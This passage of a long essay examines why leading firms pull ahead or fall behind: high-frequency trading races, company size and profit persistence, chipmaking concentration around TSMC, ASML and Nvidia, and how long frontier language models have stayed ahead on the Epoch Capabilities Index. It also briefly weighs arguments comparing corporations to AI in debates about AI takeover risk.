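Winners also have to pay for their speed. Suppose the races in a market are worth $10 million a year and the best equipment costs $2 million a year. By the free-entry formula, there is room for five equally fast firms, which together would spend the whole prize. If faster equipment then comes out at $3 million a year, any firm that wants to keep winning must buy it. The prize is still $10 million, so the market now has room for only three firms. Budish and colleagues reach a similar result in their model, where firms keep investing in speed until the cost uses up the gains from racing.

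Real firms seem to keep more than this. Baron and colleagues found profit margins of 27% to 65% of trading revenue in the accounts of five high-speed traders. Fixed costs, including technology and communications, were 18% to 27% of revenue in 2014 at the three firms for which they give a comparison. Virtu, one of the five, told prospective investors that it had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days.

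These accounts may overstate how profitable racing is, because they come from firms that survived and include income from other activities. Still, they suggest that a firm needs more than money to be among the fastest. Any firm can rent the same space beside the exchange, but writing software that makes full use of it takes skilled people. Trading firms guard their methods closely and often bind staff with non-compete agreements, which creates a barrier to entry even where anyone can buy the equipment.

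### Frequent batch auctions

Budish and colleagues blame the race on the rule that exchanges process orders continuously and one at a time. They propose frequent batch auctions instead, in which an exchange would collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, then carry out all possible trades together at a single price.

This would make a small advantage in speed almost worthless. Firm A, whose orders take 100 microseconds, could beat firm B, whose orders take 105, only if the news arrived in the 5-microsecond window when A still had time to reach the next auction and B did not. With an auction every tenth of a second, that would happen about once in 20,000 times. Otherwise, both firms would miss the auction or both would reach it, and if both reached it, they would have to compete on price. Both would know that the shares the dealer was offering at $10.00 were now worth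 $10.01, and they would bid against each other until most of the profit went to the dealer.

Dealers who no longer expected to lose these races could offer everyone better prices. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut the cost investors pay to trade immediately by about 17%. The figure ranges from 7% to 42% under other definitions of a race.

One objection is that the harm is too small to justify rebuilding the market. Races add about £42 to the cost of trading £1 million of shares. Aquilina and colleagues agree that ordinary households need not worry about that when they save for retirement, but large investors trade enough for it to matter. Baron and colleagues measured everything that high-speed traders earned from other investors in the Swedish shares, and also found the cost surprisingly small.

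Batch auctions could also work badly if only one exchange adopted them. Its customers would have to wait for the next auction without knowing the final price, and some would probably take their orders to an exchange that could fill them at once. The reform would also leave other advantages in place, such as being able to predict prices better than rivals.

Exchanges have a financial reason to keep the present system. They now make their money from selling data and speed rather than from trading fees, according to a talk by Budish summarised in a16z crypto's *High-frequency trading and the design of financial markets*. An exchange that made speed worthless would lose part of that income, and its best customers for speed are the firms that win the races.

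## Companies: easy to found, yet a few grow far larger than the rest

High-speed trading is a narrow business with a handful of leading firms. The argument about AI includes the much broader claim that companies in general don't get far ahead of one another. It builds on an older comparison between companies and intelligent machines. Kuipers (2012), for example, argued that corporations are artificial intelligent agents that already share the world with humans, and thought the risk of a takeover by intelligent robots was very small.

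Some people expect an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI improves itself, the improved version makes further improvements, and its abilities soon far exceed those of humans. In the 2014 discussions of Bostrom's book, Katja Grace observed that the arguments for this do not seem to depend on the AI being software. A company can also use its abilities to improve them, for instance by hiring better managers who then hire better staff, yet no company has had such an explosion. Anyone who expects one from AI but not from companies has to name a relevant difference. Grace thought such differences were not hard to find, but that people should spell them out.

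Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, tested the argument that AI could destroy humanity or permanently take control from it by replacing "AI system" with "corporation". The rewritten argument is that corporations pursue goals, those goals differ from what is good for people, and corporations can do far more than any individual, so they should end up controlling the future. Few people believe this about corporations, so Grace concluded that the argument proves too much. There may be good reasons why corporations are safe, perhaps that they are not clever or coherent enough, or that the humans inside them hold them back. But then anyone making the argument about AI has to include those reasons and show that they don't apply to AI. AI Impacts' list *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024) still includes this as an objection that needs an answer.

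### What might hold companies back

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, gives the fullest answer. One difference it describes is that people's abilities combine well on some tasks and badly on others. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any single engineer could, because thousands of people can work on different parts. But a company the size of Microsoft that entered a Go tournament in 2010 could have done little better than send its strongest player. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives examples of tasks where abilities combine well, such as a hospital offering many more treatments than any one doctor could.

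The benefit of extra people can shrink quickly. Suppose a company asks each employee for a strategic plan and uses the best one. If the quality of the plans follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Having a hundred times as many people therefore only roughly doubles the advantage over an average plan, even if the managers can always tell which plan is best. Not everyone accepts that this limit is fundamental. The discussion around AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* includes the view that clever enough organisation might let ordinary minds together achieve the depth of a greater one.

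Companies also depend on human staff, who think at human speed and have interests of their own. Arbital points out that if a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the company would get most of the benefit while the individuals involved would risk prison. An AI might have no such conflict with its own parts. It could also run more copies of itself whenever it had more hardware, while a company that wants another engineer as good as its best has to find and train a new person.

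Finally, companies have many rivals. Arbital describes a world in which each corporation faces others its own size, larger alliances, governments, and trading partners it needs. Rivals can copy a successful method, often by hiring the people who know it, as banks and hedge funds did with pairs trading.

In the 2014 discussion, Grace separated two questions: whether an organisation could rapidly become much more capable than it is now, and whether it could do so without others catching up. The limits on combining people bear mainly on the first question. Ease of entry, like the preceding points about rivals and copying, bears only on the second. So if companies do pull far ahead of their rivals despite easy entry, something else must explain why none has taken over the world.

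### Founding a company and keeping it open

Founding a company is easy. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *US business applications fell faster than projected employer startups* that people in the United States filed 501,609 business applications in October 2026. The US Census Bureau expects only 27,867 of them, about one in 18, to lead to a business with paid staff within a year. An application is just a filing for a tax number, and Nordqvist explains that an owner may trade alone for a long time or drop the plan.

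LendingTree's *22.1% of New US Businesses Close Within a Year*, based on official data to March 2025, reports that 48.6% of new businesses close within five years and 65.3% within ten. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found the same ten-year rate for businesses that opened in 2013. Both sources count individual locations, so a chain shutting one shop counts as a closure.

The risk of closing falls with age. If 22.1% of businesses closed every year, only about 8% would survive for ten years, but about 35% do. The five- and ten-year figures suggest that about 7% or 8% close each year between those ages, though the two figures come from different groups of businesses. A new business is therefore much more likely to close than the established one it hopes to displace.

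Industries that are easy to enter do not always have higher failure rates. LendingTree's analyst blames easy entry for failures in the information industry, where 28.4% of new businesses close in the first year. But the first-year rate is 14.7% for restaurants and hotels and 15.6% for shops, many of which are also easy to open. In mining and oil extraction, where a newcomer usually needs expensive equipment, it is 22.3%.

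### A few very large firms

The firms that survive differ enormously in size. *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026), from the US Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, counts 36.2 million small businesses, of which 82.3% have no employees, and 21,041 large ones. Small businesses employ 45.9% of private-sector workers. The large firms, about 0.3% of all firms with employees, therefore employ the other 54.1%. They average about 3,500 workers each, compared with about ten at a small business that has employees.

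In *Zipf Distribution of U.S. Firm Sizes* (2001), Robert Axtell used census data on American firms with employees to show that the share of firms above a given size is roughly proportional to one divided by that size. For every hundred firms with at least 100 workers, about ten have at least 1,000 and about one has at least 10,000.

Suppose 1,000 firms follow this rule exactly, so that the second-largest is half the size of the largest, the third-largest is a third of its size, and so on. The largest then employs about 13% of the workers, and the top ten employ 39%. With a million firms, the largest still employs about 7%, so multiplying the number of firms by a thousand only about halves its share. If this rule holds, the number of companies in an economy is a poor guide to how large the biggest can become.

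The real economy is less unequal than this at the very top. Under the exact rule, the largest of the 6.4 million American firms with employees would employ about 6% of private-sector workers. Walmart, the largest private employer, employs about 1.6 million people in the United States, or about 1.2%.

Luck alone can make some firms far larger than others. In 1931 the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's percentage growth does not depend on its size. Imagine 1,024 identical firms with 100 workers each, in a market with no barriers to entry. Every year each firm has an even chance of growing by 25% or shrinking by 20%, so a good year and a bad year cancel out. After ten years the typical firm still has 100 workers, but on average one firm will have had ten good years in a row and grown to 931. With about a million firms and twenty years, the luckiest would have almost 8,700.

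Proportional growth on its own keeps spreading firm sizes further apart and never settles into Axtell's pattern. It can produce that pattern if firms also have a minimum size and new firms replace those that fall below it. The model is only an approximation, because small firms that survive tend to grow faster than large ones, and their growth varies more. Still, it is a good reason not to infer a lasting advantage from a firm's size alone, since a firm that got ahead by luck is as likely as any other to have a bad year next.

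### Wealth, sales and productivity

Shareholders' gains are even more concentrated than jobs. In *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* (2018), Hendrik Bessembinder calculated how much more about 25,300 listed American companies had earned for their shareholders since 1926 than the same money would have earned in short-term government debt. The total by the end of 2016 was almost $35 trillion. Ninety companies accounted for just over half of it, and the best-performing 4% accounted for all of it, because the rest together did no better than government debt. Bessembinder later extended the data to 2022, by which time the total was about $55 trillion and almost 59% of stocks had reduced their owners' wealth.

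Some of this would happen by chance, since returns compound in the same way as the sizes of the imaginary firms above. Bessembinder's figures also compare companies across the whole stock market, including some that never competed with each other. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), by Autor, Dorn, Katz and colleagues, provides better evidence about leads within markets. It uses US census data from 1982 to 2012 to measure the share of sales going to the four largest firms in each narrowly defined industry. On average, that share rose from about 38% to 43% in manufacturing and from about 15% to 30% in retail. Concentration rose more in industries with faster technical progress, which suggests that many of the winners were more productive than their rivals rather than merely better protected.

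National figures can overstate the loss of competition, though. Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter, in *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration* (2021), found that many American industries had become more concentrated nationally but less concentrated locally. When a national chain opens a shop in a town, it gains national market share, but customers in that town may have one more shop to choose from.

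The productivity gap between top firms and the rest has also grown. In *The Best versus the Rest* (2016), Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal compared the most productive 5% of firms in each industry with all the others, across a group of rich countries. From 2001 to 2013, output per worker at the top firms grew by about 2.8% a year in manufacturing and 3.6% in services, compared with 0.6% and 0.4% at the rest. Over twelve years, those rates widen the gap by about 30% in manufacturing and 45% in services. But the researchers reselected the top 5% each year, so the wider gap does not show that the same firms stayed ahead.

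One possible cause is that knowledge now spreads more slowly from leaders to followers. In *What Happened to US Business Dynamism?* (2023), Akcigit and Ates test several explanations using a model in which firms compete for the lead in each market. A follower can catch up through its own research or by using knowledge that leaks from the leader, for instance when a patent expires. If less leaks out, leads last longer and leaders can charge more. Followers that are far behind also try less hard, because one success would no longer bring them level, and potential newcomers have less reason to enter. Akcigit and Ates find that a slower spread of knowledge best explains the changes in the American economy since about 1980, including a falling share of new firms.

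This is an inference from how well the model fits, since nobody can measure the spread of knowledge directly. Patents give some support, as the 1% of patenting firms with the most patents received about 35% of new ones in the early 1980s and nearly half by the 2010s. If the explanation is right, catching up with the leader could become harder even if registering a company became easier every year.

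### How long high profits last

For most companies, high profits fade quickly. Fama and French, in *Forecasting Profitability and Earnings* (2000), estimated that a typical American company's profitability moves about 38% of the way back towards its expected level each year. At that rate, a company whose return on assets is 10 percentage points above its expected level will be 6.2 points above it after one year and 0.9 points above it after five. Profits fade partly because of competition and partly because some of the high profit was luck that doesn't last, as with trading strategies picked after a good run.

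*Profits in the Long Run* (Mueller, 1986) followed large American manufacturers from 1950 to 1972. Their profits moved towards the average, but some companies settled permanently above it. Such companies are rare. *Sustained Competitive Advantage* (Wiggins and Ruefli, 2002) covers 6,772 firms in 40 industries over 25 years. About 5% of them outperformed their industry for ten years or more, and only about 0.5% did so for twenty.

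Many companies don't last long enough to keep a lead for decades. *The Mortality of Companies* (Daepp and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 25,000 listed North American companies and found that about half disappeared within roughly ten years, regardless of their age. Many of those had merged with or sold themselves to another company, so disappearing was often not a sign of failure.

### When the threat of entry is enough

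Profits can stay low even with few competitors if newcomers could enter at any moment. The economist William Baumol developed this idea in *Contestable Markets* (1982). In a perfectly contestable market, a newcomer can enter on equal terms and leave without losing any money. Even a firm with no competitors has to keep its prices low, because if it raised them, a newcomer could enter, undercut it, collect the profit and leave before the first firm responded.

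The newcomer's sunk cost, *S*, protects the established firm. If the established firm takes *t* years to cut its prices, entering the market briefly is worthwhile for a newcomer if the profit available in that time exceeds *S*. The established firm can therefore safely earn at most about *S*/*t* a year.

Suppose a newcomer needs a $20 million aircraft that it can resell for $19 million, and the established airline takes three months to respond. *S* is $1 million and *t* is 0.25 years, so the airline can earn up to about $4 million a year before entry becomes worthwhile for the newcomer. If the newcomer instead needs a $20 million factory that would resell for only $2 million, that limit rises to about $72 million a year. Both newcomers need the same amount of money to start, but the established firm is far better protected in the second market.

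The result depends heavily on how fast the established firm can react. An airline that changed its fares within a day could earn up to $365 million a year even though the newcomer would lose only $1 million by leaving. Critics of Baumol's theory emphasized this, since most firms can change their prices much faster than a rival can start a business.

Airlines have also provided some of the best evidence that the threat of entry affects established companies. *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2008) examined routes where Southwest, a low-cost American airline, already served both airports but did not yet fly between them. The established airlines cut their fares substantially, and more than half of Southwest's total effect on their fares came before it flew the route. But Southwest was a single strong rival with aircraft and staff already at both airports.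 There is little reason to think fares would have moved just because millions of people could have registered an airline.

Much of the cost of training an AI model is sunk, because a developer can't sell back compute it has already used. Renting computers reduces the loss from leaving the market, but the developer still can't recover the money it spent training a model nobody wants.

### Ninety per cent of a market

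Some companies have pulled very far ahead of their rivals. Standard Oil refined roughly 90% of American oil around 1880. Its share had fallen to about 65% by 1911, when the Supreme Court upheld an order to break it up. New competitors eroded its lead, but this took about thirty years and depended on new oil fields in Texas and elsewhere that Standard Oil did not control.

Google's lead in web search shows that something similar can happen where customers can switch for free. Anyone can put a search engine on the internet, but a US federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. The judge found that Google handled about 80% of American searches in 2009 and nearly 90% in 2020. Microsoft's Bing had about 6%, although Microsoft had spent close to $100 billion on search over two decades. Google's results were widely considered better, and having more users gave it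 more data to improve them. Google also paid phone makers, browser developers and others $26.3 billion in 2021 to make it the default search engine, an amount very few firms could match.

In some markets, a company can gain a large and lasting lead, although the typical company's advantage fades within a few years. An argument about how far ahead an AI developer could get has to consider the exceptions, because it concerns the most successful competitor, not the average one.

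### Why no company grows as large as the economy

Even the largest companies are small next to the world economy. Walmart sold about $680 billion of goods and services in the year to January 2025, equal to about 0.6% of world output. After paying its suppliers for the goods, it had about $170 billion left, or 0.15% of world output.

Fast growth cannot continue for long on this scale. A company that started with $1 billion of sales and grew by 30% a year would overtake the world's present output in about 44 years. Real companies slow down well before that, partly because a firm with half of a market can at most double its share. Like Medallion, they run out of profitable places to use their advantage. To keep growing, they have to enter markets where they may have no advantage. Google had the money, the engineers and a huge number of users when it launched a social network, Google+, in 2011,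 but it failed to displace Facebook and closed the consumer version in 2019.

Governments also limit companies, which they can tax, regulate or break up. The most powerful governments command far more money and force than any business. Companies are therefore a somewhat misleading guide to how far an organisation can get ahead. States are much harder to found, and some have conquered large parts of the world and held them for centuries.

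Easy entry is therefore probably not the main reason no company dominates the economy. It did not prevent very large leads in oil refining and web search, but those leads either stayed within one market or drew government action. An AI developer would face the same limits unless the advantage that put it ahead in one market also put it ahead in most others. That is more plausible for a general-purpose technology than for a chain of shops or a search engine, though the developer would also have to keep its rivals from using the same technology.

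## Advanced chips: how rising costs left few makers at the front

Computing is a general-purpose technology with a much longer record than AI. For decades, demand from one industry after another paid for faster chips, which attracted buyers in new industries. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) cites an estimate that a third of American productivity growth since 1974 came from information technology. Despite the growing demand for chips, the number of companies able to make the most advanced ones fell from more than twenty to three.

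### From 27 makers to three

This section covers logic chips, which carry out calculations, not memory chips, which store data. Every few years, makers shrink the transistors to fit more on a chip, and each round of shrinking is called a generation. Generations are named after a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre), but according to WikiChip's *Technology Node*, the names stopped matching any real dimension long ago. The same page lists the companies that reached each generation.

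| Generation | Approximate year | Makers |
|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 2001 | 27 |
| 90 nm | 2003 | 19 |
| 65 nm | 2005 | 14 |
| 45 nm | 2007 | 14 |
| 32 nm | 2009 | 10 |
| 22 nm | 2012 | 6 |
| 14 nm | 2014 | 6 |
| 10 nm | 2016 | 3 |

These counts include companies that arrived years late. Thompson and Spanuth count only those with a leading-edge plant at the time, and find 25 in 2002–03 and four in 2014–16. One of the four, GlobalFoundries, dropped out in 2018, leaving Intel, Samsung and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

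A plant for the next generation of chips cost about $7 billion in 2017, and the cost had risen 11% a year for 25 years. At that rate, a plant would cost about $18 billion now. The technology blog manishklach, a weaker source, puts the cost at $20–28 billion.

Rising costs pushed some companies out of making the most advanced chips, but most of them stayed in business. GlobalFoundries and its Taiwanese competitor UMC still make older kinds of chip, which sell in large numbers for cars and household goods.

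### TSMC, ASML and Nvidia

TSMC makes chips to other companies' designs. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026) gives it 75% of this contract business, followed by Samsung with about 6% and the Chinese maker SMIC with 5%. TSMC's share was 65% in the second quarter of 2024. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports a similar figure for mid-2026 from the research firm TrendForce. TrendForce puts TSMC's contract chip sales in 2025 at $122.5 billion, nearly ten times Samsung's $12.6 billion.

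TSMC's share is smaller if the market is defined more broadly. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expected TSMC to have 44% this year under a definition that includes companies that make chips they design themselves.

All three leading makers depend on a Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the finest circuit patterns. These machines use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The previous kind used 193 nanometres, and the industry was stuck there for years because the next step needed different light sources and optics, according to an article in Communications of the ACM. ASML delivered its first prototypes in 2006, but chip plants did not use the technology for mass production until about 2019. ASML remains the only company that sells such machines. It has competitors in older equipment, and MacroPolo's *AI Chips Key Takeaways* put its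 share of all chip-printing machines at about 75%.

Nvidia designs the leading chips for AI and has TSMC make them. The research group Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 Nvidia accounted for about half of all AI chips sold and over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use. Google came second, mainly with chips for its own data centres.

These three leads partly protect one another. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) describes a shortage of capacity to make the most advanced chips. Nvidia and most of its competitors use the same TSMC plants, so a competitor with a better design may have to wait to sell it in large numbers.

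### Why a larger market did not bring more makers

Under the free-entry formula, a market should hold twice as many firms if its profit doubles and the entry cost stays the same. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), John Sutton explained why the entry cost often doesn't stay the same.

Sutton distinguished two kinds of sunk cost. An exogenous sunk cost depends on the technology alone, like the price of the smallest workable factory. An endogenous sunk cost is one that firms choose, because spending more makes buyers willing to pay more. *Vertical Product Differentiation and Competition in the Supermarket Industry* (Ellickson, 2000) uses computer chips to illustrate the second kind. Buyers value a processor mainly for its speed, so a maker that builds a better plant can charge more for its chips.

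TSMC earned 13% more per wafer (the disc of silicon from which makers cut chips) in 2019 than in 2014, according to EMSNow's *Revenue per Wafer Rising As Demand Grows for sub-7nm IC Processes*. Over the same period, revenue per wafer fell by 2% at GlobalFoundries, 14% at UMC and 19% at SMIC, none of which had gone beyond the 12 and 14 nm generations.

Suppose one generation of chips brings in a combined $60 billion of profit before entry costs, and each maker must spend $10 billion on plants and research. There is room for six makers. Then a new use for chips doubles the profit to $120 billion. At the old cost there would be room for 12, but one of the six spends $20 billion on a much better process and starts taking the others' customers. The rest must match it or stop making the most advanced chips. Once every maker spends $20 billion, there is still room for only six, and if spending reaches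 $30 billion, there is room for four.

Sutton's argument also shows that such a market cannot break up into many small firms, however large it becomes. Suppose a firm that spends twice as much as any rival can earn at least 10% of the market's total sales as profit, before subtracting what it spent. If 100 equal firms shared sales of $1 billion, each would sell $10 million and could spend no more than that on quality. A newcomer could spend $20 million and earn at least $100 million. Entry stays profitable until the biggest spender spends 5% of the market's sales, because a newcomer would then have to spend 10%, which is all it can count on earning. To cover that spending, the biggest spender needs at least 5% of the market's sales. In a market ten times as large, every dollar amount is ten times as large, so the minimum share is still 5%.

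The evidence for the theory comes largely from the food industry. Sutton studied twenty food and drink markets in six countries. Ellickson compared American cities of different sizes and found that the four largest supermarket chains in a city had at least about 30% of sales, even in the biggest cities. For small grocery shops, which compete mostly on location, the equivalent minimum fell below 10%. Supermarkets compete by building larger shops with a wider choice of goods, so they can keep spending more to compete as a city grows.

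Thompson and Spanuth report that the combined cost of plants and process development rose by about 13% a year, while chip sales rose by about 5%. At those rates, sales relative to costs would fall by 64% over 14 years. If profit grew in line with sales, rising costs would reduce the number of chip makers from 25 to nine under the free-entry formula.

Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, give a version of the formula, taken from Sutton, that allows for weaker price competition when there are fewer firms:

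*N* = √(*S*/*σ*),

where *N* is the number of firms, *S* is the size of the market and *σ* is the sunk cost of entry. This version predicts 15 makers. The real number was four, so rising costs alone do not account for the whole decline. Both formulas assume that the firms are identical, and chip makers were not. Intel had by far the largest share of the leading market, so the others had fewer sales over which to spread the same costs.

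Thompson and Spanuth also projected that, if these trends continued, the market would support only one leading maker by some point between 2026 and 2032. They meant this as a sign that the trends could not continue, and sales have indeed grown much faster since. Counterpoint Research reports that revenue from contract chipmaking rose by 26% in 2025 and was 36% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, largely because of AI. The boom has not yet added a fourth maker to the three still at the front, and the largest of them has gained market share.

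Having few chipmakers does not necessarily hurt buyers. In Ford and Stern's simulation, once firms start competing on quality, market growth leads to fewer firms and higher prices, but quality rises faster than prices.

### Learning by doing

Experience also helps the firms already in the market. Chips are so hard to make that up to 90% of a new product's early output can be faulty. With practice, a plant may bring that below 10%, which lowers the average cost of a working chip.

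Economists call this learning by doing. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) measured it for seven generations of memory chip from 1974 to 1992, using quarterly sales by 32 companies. Costs fell by an average of 20% each time accumulated output doubled. A company learned about three times as much from each additional chip it made as from each additional chip a competitor made. But its competitors together had usually made more than three times as many chips as it had, so it learned more from their combined production than from its own. It learned as much from foreign competitors as from domestic ones.

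These spillovers can greatly reduce a leader's cost advantage. Suppose a leader has made 40 million chips, a follower has made 20 million, and other companies have made 140 million between them. If companies learned only from their own production, the leader's costs would be 20% below the follower's. But if each chip made by a competitor adds as much experience as 0.3 of a company's own chips, the leader has the equivalent of 88 million chips of experience, the follower has 74 million, and the leader's cost advantage shrinks to about 5%.

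Experience with one generation of memory chips also helped little with the next. Irwin and Klenow found that it carried over in only two of the seven generations, and only weakly. One company usually introduced a new chip first, and often had as many as 20 competitors later. This learning gives the leader an advantage for a few years, but companies largely have to start again with the next generation.

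This evidence may not fully apply to TSMC. Irwin and Klenow had to infer companies' costs from prices and market shares, their data end in 1992, and memory chips are more standardised than logic chips. Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that learning in chip plants comes from deliberate work on reducing faults rather than from volume alone, and that some of it is lost when a company moves a process to a new setting. If a company cannot move all of its knowledge between its own sites, a newcomer will not get that knowledge simply by buying the same machines.

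### Who captures the value

A company that makes a general-purpose technology usually can't collect most of the benefit from it, even if it has most of the market. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, whose definition of the term appears earlier, explained why in 1995. The technology is worth little until its users make inventions of their own, and they will do so only if they expect to keep part of the gain.

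A maker of medical scanners, for example, could earn an extra $100 million with a faster chip, but must first spend $40 million on new software. It would therefore pay at most $60 million for the chips. Once it has written the software, though, it would pay up to $100 million, and the chip maker could raise the price. A scanner maker that expects this will not write the software, and the chip maker will sell it nothing. Both would do better if the chip maker could commit to a moderate price before the scanner maker writes the software.

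If a second customer would pay at most $40 million for the same chips and the seller has to charge everyone the same price, the seller earns the most by charging $40 million. It then collects $80 million, and the scanner maker keeps $20 million of the gain. Each purchase also benefits other customers by helping to pay for the next, better chip, but no customer considers that when deciding how much to buy. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that both sides will tend to invest too little.

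The totals roughly fit this account. Thompson and Spanuth put the chip industry's 2016 revenue at $343 billion, less than 0.5% of world output, although computing had contributed a large part of productivity growth. AI developers now spend very large sums on chips, so chip makers may keep more of the gains.

Chip companies do not capture value in proportion to their market shares. In 2024 ASML had no competitor in extreme ultraviolet machines, and its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of production, was about 51%. TSMC's was about 56%. Nvidia's was about 75% in its financial year to January 2025, although it faced more direct competition than ASML. ASML buys expensive parts from specialist suppliers, and having only a few customers for its best machines probably limits what it can charge.

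High prices also give buyers a reason to become competitors. Thompson and Spanuth put the fixed cost of producing a specialised chip with the best available process at about $80 million in 2018, roughly a ninetieth of the cost of a new plant. A company the size of Google can easily afford that, so Nvidia's position is easier to challenge than TSMC's.

### How Intel lost its lead

High barriers to entry kept newcomers out, but they did not protect Intel's lead. In the early 2010s, Intel was about three years ahead in manufacturing. It began selling chips with a new kind of transistor, the FinFET, in 2012, and Samsung and TSMC followed in 2015. Intel reached the 14 nm generation in 2014 and expected to make 10 nm chips in large numbers by about 2016, but did not do so until 2019. WikiChip treats Intel's 10 nm as comparable to other makers' 7 nm, and TSMC had started mass production of its 7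 nm chips in 2018, which put Intel about a year behind.

Intel seems to have fallen behind TSMC mainly because it gambled on shrinking its transistors by an unusually large amount in one step. Doing this with 193-nanometre light meant exposing parts of each chip several times, and too many chips came out faulty. TSMC used the same light for its first 7 nm process but attempted less. It then began using extreme ultraviolet light in 2019, while Intel's first chips made with it did not go on sale until 2023. Lack of access to the technology doesn't explain Intel's delay, since in 2012 Intel invested more than TSMC or Samsung in ASML, which makes the extreme ultraviolet machines.

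Intel fell behind despite spending heavily. Thompson and Spanuth report that it spent $183 billion on research and new plants over a decade. That is well above what TSMC spent in the same period, though much of Intel's spending went into designing chips. Sutton's theory explains why staying at the front costs so much, but spending that much does not guarantee that a company stays there.

TSMC may also have learned faster because it made chips for many companies, while Intel made chips almost entirely for itself. TSMC began making Apple's phone processors in the mid-2010s, when phones were outselling personal computers by a wide margin. AMD, Intel's old competitor in processors, no longer needed leading plants of its own to compete with Intel, because it could design a chip and have TSMC make it. From 2020, Apple also began replacing the Intel processors in its computers with chips that it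 designed and TSMC made.

Slower progress in general-purpose processors, Intel's main product, also helped Nvidia. Thompson and Spanuth calculated how many units a specialised chip must sell to be worth its extra cost. A chip that did one task 100 times faster had to sell about 83,000 units when general-purpose processors improved by 48% a year, but only 15,000 once improvement slowed to 8% a year. Buyers had less reason to wait for the next ordinary processor, so it became worth designing chips for narrower uses, including AI.

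Intel has since partly caught up. TechInsights reports that Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm chips on the market in the first quarter of 2026, and it did not expect TSMC's until the third. Names like "2 nm" are a poor guide to quality, however, and being first has so far brought few outside customers. TSMC's share of contract work rose in the third quarter of 2025. Lapedus, in *TSMC Gains Foundry Share But Others Lose Ground*, noted that Intel was not among the ten largest contract makers in late 2025, despite reports of orders from Apple and Nvidia, and that people expected its contract business to keep losing money.

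### State-funded entrants

TSMC is the most successful state-funded entrant. Taiwan's government provided almost half of its starting capital in 1987, when plants were far cheaper, and the company needed about thirty years to overtake Intel. For most of that time, its technology trailed that of the leading chipmakers, and it made chips for customers who did not need the most advanced ones.

Government investors can also become unwilling to keep funding advanced chipmaking. An investment company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi created GlobalFoundries from AMD's plants in 2009, and GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7 nm process in 2018 because of the cost.

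SMIC, founded in 2000 and backed by the Chinese state, has come closest since. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports that SMIC narrowed the gap with Samsung in total contract sales in the second quarter of 2026, though most of SMIC's chips belong to older generations. Export controls prevent it from buying ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it has to make its most advanced chips with repeated exposures to 193-nanometre light, the method Intel struggled with. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a working prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine, which had not yet produced a usable chip.

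Japan is trying to reach the front in a single step through Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 with large government subsidies. Rapidus made its first 2 nm test transistors in July 2025, using technology from IBM, and planned to start mass production in 2027. The US government has chosen to support an existing maker, taking a stake of about 10% in Intel in August 2025.

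## Leading language models since 2023: how long each leader stayed ahead

Language models learn from huge amounts of text and can write, answer questions and program. Their developers overtake one another much faster than chip makers, who have held leads for years. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, stayed ahead for almost a year, the longest lead since the start of 2023. Leading models since then have typically stayed ahead for about seven weeks, but all of them have come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

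### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Tests of AI wear out, which makes it hard to compare models from different years. Nearly every new model may get full marks on a test that separated good models from bad ones in 2023. The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with this by combining more than 50 tests, known as benchmarks, into one scale. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to the results on each benchmark. In its simplest form, the curve is

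score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets half marks.

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 120, a hard one has a difficulty of 150, and *a* is 0.2 for both. On the easy benchmark, a model with a capability of 110 scores 12% and one at 130 scores 88%, but models at 140 and 160 both score at least 98%. On the hard benchmark, those last two score 12% and 88%. If enough models take both benchmarks, Epoch can work out how much harder the hard one is, and then compare models that never took the same test. Epoch estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together from the results.

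Epoch set the index's arbitrary scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete, measured by how long they take a person.

### GPT-4's year in front

In Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026, GPT-4 has 126.2 points. Google's PaLM 2, released two months after GPT-4, has 114.7, and Anthropic's Claude 2, released in July 2023, has 119.5. By August 2023, another Anthropic model had narrowed the gap with GPT-4 to about five points. According to Epoch AI, the best models of that period improved by about six points a year, so five points was about ten months of progress.

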